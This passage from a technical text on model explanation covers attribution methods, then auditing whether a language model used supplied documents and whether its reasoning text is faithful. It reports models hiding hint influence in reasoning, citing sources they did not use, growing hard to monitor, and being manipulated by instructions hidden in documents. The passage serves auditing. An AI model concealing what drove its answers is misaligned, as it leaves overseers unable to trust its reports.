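*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks. A gradient is the slope of the output as one input changes slightly. The slope at the input's actual value can mislead because the output may have levelled off there. In one of the paper's examples, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero even though the input accounts for the whole output.

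Integrated Gradients therefore collects the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a computer averages the slope at 20 to 300 points on the line and multiplies the average by the input's change from the baseline. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the output minus the baseline output. The method needs the network's gradients, so an outsider with only query access usually has to ask the operator to run it.

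For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. The first factor in the formula is then zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit even if the model relies on it. This could matter for a chest X-ray, where the air around a collapsed lung shows up dark.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Suppose a lender has two figures for an applicant's monthly income and counts the lower one. Her payslip shows $1,000, her bank statement shows $3,000, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the full $1,000 to the payslip, because the payslip figure stays lower as both figures rise proportionally from zero to their actual values. Shapley values assign $500 to each document, because they average over both orders in which an analyst could switch the figures from zero to their actual values, and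 the second switch always raises the result from zero to $1,000. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give an abstract version of this example, acknowledge that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". An applicant who wants to know which document to correct would learn more from Integrated Gradients. But its score of zero for the bank statement would mislead her if the dispute were about whether the lender took that document into account at all.

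### What an attribution cannot show

Suppose a score depends on one input, the percentage *t* of her credit limit that an applicant is using, and that the lender likes this to be 30%:

score = 60 − |t − 30|

The applicant uses 40% of her credit and the baseline is 20%. Both score 50, so the attribution for *t* is zero, even though her score would fall to 49 at 41% and rise to 60 at 30%. With a baseline of 0%, which scores 30, the attribution becomes +20, and someone might conclude that she should use more of her credit, which would lower her score.

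Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

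The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously over a range around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside that range. Second, the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and to follow connected straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. The loan formula does not satisfy the first, because its three inputs are yes-or-no.

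Now suppose an investigator wants to know whether a score falls or stays flat when *t* rises slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. *Specificity* is the chance of correctly answering "flat", taking the worst case among all the models that are flat there. *Sensitivity* is the chance of correctly answering "falls", again in the worst case. The theorem states that for any way of reading the attribution,

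specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the investigator wants to tell apart.

The proof changes the model far from the applicant. For example, the score can stay the same for *t* between 35% and 45% while the line below 35% is redrawn so that the score at 20% is 10, 50 or 90. The attribution for an applicant at 40% then becomes +40, 0 or −40 respectively. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution, so the attribution alone cannot reveal how the model behaves near the applicant.

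This rules out some common inferences. A positive attribution does not show that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not show that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether the models people train behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined specific models. For a very simple family of curves, they showed that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether small changes to the input mattered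 much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did well on images, but that result is less relevant here because the test changed one pixel at a time and few disputes are about a single pixel.

### Where attributions work, and when to query instead

For a model that is a plain weighted sum, attributions are easy to interpret. Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of each input, treating the inputs as independent, as

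φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the input's weight. If a score adds 2 points for each year in the same job, and the applicant has 3 years against an average of 8, her job history gets −10. A reader who knows the average can work back to the 2 points per year and correctly predict the effect of another year. Even here, an applicant with exactly 8 years would get zero, although the model uses job history for everyone.

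When a model adds up separate curved functions of its inputs, attributions also measure exactly how much the score changes between each input's baseline and its actual value. The score based on *t* is such a model, with a single function. An attribution of zero for *t* correctly indicates that using 40% of the limit gives the same score as using 20%, but it doesn't show whether using 41% would change the score. When inputs interact, as the two default records do, there is no single correct way to divide even the change from the baseline among them.

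For questions about what would happen if a fact changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than some maximum rate L. Suppose an investigator wants to detect whether changing an input by up to δ ever moves the output by at least ε. Random trials never raise a false alarm, and with *n* trials the chance of detecting a real effect is

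1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a detection rate of 92%. For ten inputs that may act in any combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Because the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs, attributions remain useful for narrowing the search when nobody knows which fact matters.

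### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often met such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

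Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

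The methods sometimes agree. On photographs, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the same image patches had a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they dealt with conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that they didn't know what to do.

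*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs and the size of the neighbourhood, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Two methods can disagree and both be correct, as with the payslip and the bank statement. But a lender with several conflicting explanations can pick the most convenient, so someone who receives only one should ask what the others showed.

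Agreement between attribution methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. If a developer has trained a model to make the methods agree, that agreement is no longer independent support. Developers can also make attributions hide a model's reliance on a fact.

### Measuring faithfulness

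One way to choose between conflicting explanations is to measure their faithfulness, the degree to which they match how the model in fact behaves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several measures that researchers use. Three of them, with *s* for the model's score in favour of the output being explained, are:

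- *Infidelity* compares the change in *s* that the attributions predict with the change that occurs when a tester alters the input. It is the average of (predicted change − actual change)², and lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in *s* when the tester keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out. Lower is better, because those inputs should support the output by themselves.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in *s* when the tester removes those inputs and keeps the rest. Higher is better, because the model should miss them.

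Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, using each one's two highest-ranked inputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
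| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation comes first on one measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two, because the inputs interact. Input 1 matters a great deal when all the others are present, since removing it lowers the score by 12 points. But inputs 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1, so they do badly when the tester keeps nothing else.

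The same measure can also rank two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the tester makes. The loan applicant's Shapley values are −15, −15 and +5, and a rival explanation gives 0, 0 and +5. If the tester removes one item at a time, the rival has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 150, because removing either default record alone changes nothing. If the tester removes the two default records together and the letter separately, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the rival has an infidelity of 450. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence unless the lender also reports which changes it tested.

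Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure of faithfulness is correct. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of attributions can be read as several different claims. It could be a prediction about what happens when each input is removed, a ranking of the inputs, or a claim that the top few are enough to produce the decision. Someone has to choose the claim, the comparisons that test it and the way to combine the results, and then justify those choices for the intended use.

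### How a bank might choose its reasons

Credit refusal notices are a good test of this approach because American lenders must give the principal reasons accurately but may choose among methods for selecting them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed one such method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. They point out that finding the reasons is straightforward when a model simply adds up its inputs but difficult when inputs interact.

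Their procedure first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would understand. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in estimated risk among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues judge these choices by three kinds of consideration: *explanatory* (what the explanation has to explain), *institutional* (the rules that govern it) and *normative* (the purposes it serves). All three support using the standard for approval as the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The official commentary gives a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example. And applicants who want to qualify need to know where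 they fell short of the cutoff, not how they differ from an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference at the cutoff, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

Even near the cutoff, the choice of reference can change the main reason for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, payment history contributed most to the refusal. When the comparison was with narrow passers whose payment histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. Sudjianto and Burakov note that even when attributions add up correctly, they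 only explain the chosen comparison and don't show that it was the right one.

The considerations conflict over how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant for whom a short credit history and high credit use raise the estimated risk by 4 units, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 units equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 units. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If she missed the cutoff by 3.5 units, correcting it would have got her the loan, but correcting either listed factor alone would not.

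Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix that notice but would fail for the applicant with two default records, because correcting only one of them doesn't help. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't recommend one rule for all cases. They ask anyone who uses a measure to report which comparisons it makes, how it scores them, and why they chose both, so that others can challenge those choices. They also think a bank using the Shapley ranking still has to explain why dividing joint effects should determine which reasons an applicant sees. A bank could calculate both rankings and, where they differ, test the effect of changing factors in pairs before it writes the notice.

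## Checking whether a language model used the documents it was given

Attribution methods for credit models divide a single number. A language model returns text, often after reading a long file, so an investigator first has to decide what in the text should count as a difference. Suppose the board that wants to buy a rival gives a language model 40 documents, about 100,000 tokens in all, and asks for a two-page summary. Document 27 is an actuary's letter reporting a $300 million deficit in the rival's pension fund. The directors read only the summary, and a shareholder later claims they never considered the deficit.

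Four kinds of evidence might suggest that the model used the letter:

- The system's log shows that it opened document 27.
- The summary cites document 27.
- The reasoning text that the model wrote before the summary mentions the deficit.
- The summary changes when somebody removes or alters document 27 and runs the model again.

The log, the citation and the reasoning text may already be saved, which makes them easy to check, but they don't show whether the letter affected the summary. Rerunning the model can test this, although the result can still be misleading if the same fact appears elsewhere.

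### Opened documents

A log entry for document 27 may mean only that software fetched the file. As with the unread hardship letter, the model could use the file only if its text reached the model.

Some systems shorten documents before the main model sees them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that summarized its sources to about 8% of their original length. An automatic checker found that the summaries supported 86% of the citations in the answers, but the original passages supported only 12%. Mody did not calibrate the checker against human readers, so the true gap may be smaller or larger. Still, a reader who follows a citation back to the original document might not find the claim there.

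In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing the model more of each document raised the share of cited claims supported by their cited sources from 45% to 58%.

### Facts overlooked in long files

A model can receive a letter in full and still include nothing from it in the summary. *SCOUT* (2026) reports that leading models are nearly perfect at finding a single planted sentence in a long text, but it also cites a benchmark on which accuracy fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was only implicit. Writing a summary is harder than finding a planted sentence, because nobody tells the model what to look for.

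Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, gave four models 6,550 questions about long texts, with a median length of 103,000 tokens. The passages needed for the answer typically made up less than 1% of the text. Besides length, the researchers measured three things that might make a question difficult:

- *Scope* is the share of the text that the relevant passages take up.
- *Dispersion* is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first relevant passage and the last.
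- *Depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

The actuary's letter gives the deficit in one place, so its dispersion is zero. Suppose instead that document 8 gives the fund's assets and document 31 gives its liabilities, each in 150 tokens, with 57,700 other tokens between them. The dispersion is then 57,700 / 99,700, or about 0.58. The depth is two, because the model has to find both figures before it can subtract.

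As texts got longer, scores dropped sharply when the relevant passages were far apart, but stayed fairly stable when they were close together. Considered separately, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of scope, dispersion or depth went with a fall of only about one or two percentage points. These are correlations, and the four models tested did not include the most expensive ones. The results suggest that a model is fairly unlikely to miss a deficit stated outright in one letter, but more likely to miss one it has to work out from two distant documents.

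The wording of the request can also matter. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models word lists of about 128,000 tokens and asked them to find a sequence of words that met certain conditions. Most models did much worse when asked for all such sequences than when asked for any one, though Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better. Each list contained only one such sequence, so the correct answer was the same, but a model asked for all of them also has to rule out everything else. Word lists are very different from business documents, but a board that asks for a summary is also asking for all the important facts.

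Checking which model produced the summary can also help. One common test asks a model to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation that contains many similar ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper Luna model scored 41.3% on this test and its more expensive Sol model scored 91.5%. A company that switched to the cheaper model could therefore have made omissions from its summaries more likely without noticing any change in their style.

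If the board's summary leaves out the deficit, an investigator can repeat the original request, say 20 times, and count how many summaries mention it. If only two do, the system regularly leaves the deficit out, but if 19 do, the omission is rare and the board was unlucky. This test is better than asking the model whether the file mentions a deficit, because a correct "yes" would show only that the model can find the letter when told what to look for.

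That still doesn't show whether the model missed the letter or treated the deficit as too small to report. To find out, the investigator could change the deficit to $3 billion, which is more than the rival's $2 billion valuation. If the summaries now mention it, the model was probably reading the letter and leaving out the smaller figure; if not, it was more likely overlooking the letter.

### Citations that are correct but were not the basis of the answer

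Suppose the summary does report a deficit of $300 million and cites document 27. A director can open the letter and confirm that the citation is correct, but this doesn't show that the model got the figure from the letter.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between correct and faithful citations with a question about the capital of Germany. The model is given one document that states that Berlin is the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training could write "Berlin" without using either document, then cite the first. The citation would look the same if the model had relied on that document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They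 use the term "post-rationalization" for citing a source that the model did not use to reach its answer.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model designed to answer questions from documents and cite them, for post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage it did not use to produce its answer. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, added it to a passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered passage, they counted this as a sign of post-rationalization, because the added phrase gave no real evidence for the answer. Among reruns in which the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant to the question and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

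*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

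Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, whether or not the phrase reappeared, and added a control in which they planted nothing. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases. On a fourth set, about other web pages, the rate was 2.9%. The control rate was zero for all four sets of questions.

The control was needed to interpret another version of the test, in which the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 79–90% of cases, but it cited the same passage every time without the planted words, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

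They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information and answer correctly. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original, in an experiment large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. This makes sense because the training rewarded correct answers regardless of which passage the model cited.

However, a model told to answer from its documents could reasonably cite the cartoon summary once somebody has added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The moved citations are therefore better evidence that the model chooses citations by matching wording than that it ignored the documents when it wrote the answer. Either way, a reader can find the claim in document 27, but the citation does not show that the model got it there.

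That may be enough for the directors. Their duty was to consider the deficit, and a summary that stated it correctly allowed them to do so. The source matters more if the shareholder alleges that the model took an outdated figure from old news reports, or if the board had told the model to use only audited documents.

### Removing or altering documents

An investigator can test whether the model relied on the letter by removing it and repeating the request. If the summaries stop mentioning the deficit, the model was relying on the letter. If they still mention it, the same information may be in another document, such as the rival's annual accounts, or the model may have learned it in training.

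Altering the letter can distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the investigator changes $300 million to $470 million, a figure that appears nowhere else. If the summaries report $470 million, the model must be taking it from the letter. If they still report $300 million, the model is getting that figure from somewhere else. If they mention both figures, the model has probably read the letter and found a conflict with another document.

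Sometimes nobody knows which document to test. For example, the summary might state that the rival's pension costs are "fully covered" when none of the documents support this. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tracing such a statement to the parts of the input that led the model to generate it. The paper distinguishes this from finding parts that support the statement. A search for support would find nothing here, but the method might identify a sentence about health insurance that the model had misread.

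ContextCite works much like LIME, with documents or sentences as the parts. It keeps or removes each part at random with equal probability. For each altered copy of the input, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement, and it then fits a weighted sum to the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *v* is 1 if a copy keeps that part and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most of the weights *w* to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few parts. The remaining weights are the attributions.

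In one example, 32 copies were enough for an input of 98 sentences. The analysis then takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original response, although the runs can happen at the same time and can be reused to check every statement in the response. This saves little when checking 40 whole documents, since removing each one in turn takes only 40 runs, but it saves a great deal when checking 4,000 sentences. The method also needs the probability the model assigns to a given piece of text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, so an outside investigator may need the operator's help.

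ContextCite predicted the effect of removing parts of the documents better than several simpler methods did. It can also detect tampering. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. It might also reveal an instruction to leave out pension matters hidden in one of the seller's documents.

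Duplicated facts cause the same trouble here as the two default records did in the loan formula. Suppose that both the actuary's letter and the annual accounts give the $300 million deficit, and that either is enough for the model to report it:

| Documents kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and accounts | 95% | 2.9 |
| Letter only | 95% | 2.9 |
| Accounts only | 95% | 2.9 |
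| Neither | 2% | −3.9 |

Removing the letter and the accounts one at a time gives each an influence of zero. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) confirmed in controlled tests that such methods fail when content repeats. ContextCite does better because some of its copies lack both documents. Before LASSO shrinks the weights, each document would get a weight of about 3.4, half of the total difference of 6.8.

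The problem returns as the number of duplicates grows. If five documents contain the figure, a random copy of the file has a 1 in 32 chance of lacking all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of the 32 copies lacks them all. ContextCite then finds no influence for any of the five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few altered copies to check whether the weighted sum predicts them correctly, but each of these may also contain at least one of the five. As with the default records, an investigator who already has a fact in mind can avoid the problem with a joint test.

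Exact Shapley values account for every combination of documents, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that computing them is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeatedly removing documents by having a language model score the sources, but the result depends partly on how good those scores are.

Facts that the model learned in training are harder to test for, because editing the documents doesn't remove them. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite and three later methods (AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley). They compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after extra training that taught the model some of the information in them. For Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the two rankings was between 0.36 and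 0.43 across the four methods, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried and failed to adapt the methods to tell whether information came from the documents or from training.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a document that supports the answer can get a score near zero. A score of zero correctly measures the document's influence if the model would have written the same statement without it. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that the document was irrelevant. A system that discarded low-scoring documents could lose the evidence a director needs to check the claim.

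ContextCite can also understate a document's influence when one statement builds on another. Suppose the summary reads, "The pension deficit is $300 million. This is 15% of the valuation." When ContextCite tests the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still calculate 15% without the letter, and the letter gets little credit for a figure that depends on it. To avoid this, the investigator can test the first sentence or have the model write the whole summary again.

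ContextCite can't explain an omission directly, because it needs a statement to trace. If a summary never mentions the deficit, the investigator has to compare whole summaries written with and without the letter. The letter might, for example, have made the recommendation more cautious even though the word "pension" never appears.

### What the reasoning text mentions

The model's reasoning text might contain the line "Document 27 reports a $300 million pension deficit, but the seller's guarantee covers it." This shows that the document's content reached the model, unless the fact came from elsewhere. The line is less reliable evidence of how the model weighed the deficit, because the reasoning text may leave out things that affected the summary or give a reason that had no effect on it.

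Researchers test for omissions with hint experiments, which usually work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint.

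In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, including those without hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases involving written hints. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well.

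Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those falsely presented as the answer the model had chosen in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, looked for signs that the reasoning depended on the hint and found them in 69.7% of cases overall. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave a rate of 82.6%. For the hint about a professor, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A keyword search would count a sentence like "The professor prefers B, but I will work it out myself", even if the model then chose B because of the professor. The ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the 12 models under one method and first under the other.

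DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in 2025. Young suggests that the rate rose because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become more honest.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using keywords alone. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. He interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have little room to mention the hint. A board that keeps only the final summary still loses much of the evidence about what influenced that summary.

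Hint experiments reveal less about ordinary use, because a planted hint is a suspicious addition to an exam question, whereas the actuary's letter is the kind of document the model is supposed to use. This difference may greatly affect how often a model acknowledges what influenced it. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A 70% acknowledgment rate for hints therefore doesn't mean that a model's reasoning mentions 70% of the documents that influenced a summary.

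The experiments also test only whether reasoning text leaves out an influence, not how often it mentions a document that had no influence. The second error may worry the board more, because the directors want to rely on the line about document 27. An investigator has to alter the letter and run the model again to check that line.

Reasoning text may also become less complete as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

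### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests designed to trick models give too negative a picture of how faithful their explanations are. They expect these tests to become less informative as models improve and the tricks stop working. They propose testing instead whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

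The researchers tested 18 models on seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In a typical question, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then chose another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. Five other models predicted the first model's answer for this patient, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

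The measure, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Reasoning text written before the answer also helped. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides, not just a sensible case for its answer.

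However, 5–15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictions were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can contain useful information and still leave out something important. They are averages over short descriptions, in which a model is unlikely to overlook a feature, so they may not hold for a file of 40 documents. Even the best explanations produced only a little over a third of the possible improvement.

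The reasoning text is most useful to the board as a source of predictions to test. Suppose the model wrote that it left out the pension deficit because the seller's guarantee covered it. An investigator can remove the guarantee from the file and run the request again. If the deficit then appears in the summaries, that supports the stated reason. If it is still missing, the guarantee was probably not why the model left it out.

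## Examining the model's internals, or choosing a model that can be read

Removing the seller's guarantee from the board's file changes the model's input. An investigator with weight access, the ability to read and alter a model's internal parameters, can also work on the numbers the model calculates between input and output. Each layer of a language model produces a list of these numbers, called activations, for each token it reads, and the list often contains several thousand. The investigator can save the activations, search them for a fact, or change them and let the model finish its calculation.

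Examining a model's internals isn't always worth the trouble. In the stroke-model audit, reading the weights added almost nothing to what queries alone revealed. Examining them helps more when the input has no entry for the disputed fact. A language model that screens job applicants may infer an applicant's race from the name of her college, and deleting the college would also delete information about her education. An outsider usually needs the provider's help to examine a commercial model, but anyone can download and examine an open-weight one.

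### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. Suppose an investigator suspects that a lender's language model encodes whether applicants have been ill. She runs the model on 2,000 applications from people whose health she knows and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains a probe on 1,500 of these and tests it on the other 500. If 60% of the applicants were healthy, always predicting "healthy" would be right 60% of the time, so 85% accuracy shows that the activations carry information about illness.

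If the probe succeeds, the activations encode illness, but illness may not influence the model's output. The probe learned which activations to read from the investigator's labels, and the later layers of the lender's model may not use those activations. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss a fact that the activations encode in a complicated form.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model's predictions depend on the information that probes find. They used BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. For each grammatical property, they trained a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. They removed the part of the activations that lay along that direction, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this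 until the probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Commonest answer | Probe accuracy | BERT before removal | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
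| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could identify where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the random control. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not detectably correlate with how much BERT relied on the property.

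The last row shows why the control matters. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions, which seemed to destroy BERT's ability to predict words, but removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a harder test, where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, both removals left it with 4.7% accuracy, so that test gives no evidence that BERT needed grammatical relations in particular.

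Elazar and colleagues made these removals in BERT's final layer. They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a removal with no effect shows only that the later steps did not depend on the information.

### Replacing activity with that of another input

Another way to test influence is to copy activations from one run into another, which researchers call activation patching. To test a hardship letter, an investigator could proceed as follows:

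1. Run the model on an application with the letter and on a copy with a neutral letter of the same length, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the copy again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activations with those from the run with the hardship letter.
3. Let the model finish, and record how far its output moves.
4. Repeat this at other layers and tokens.

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of approval with the hardship letter and 40% with the neutral one, and replacing the activity at one place in the model raises the 40% to 64%. The replacement restores 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the letter's effect, so activity at that place is enough to produce most of the effect.

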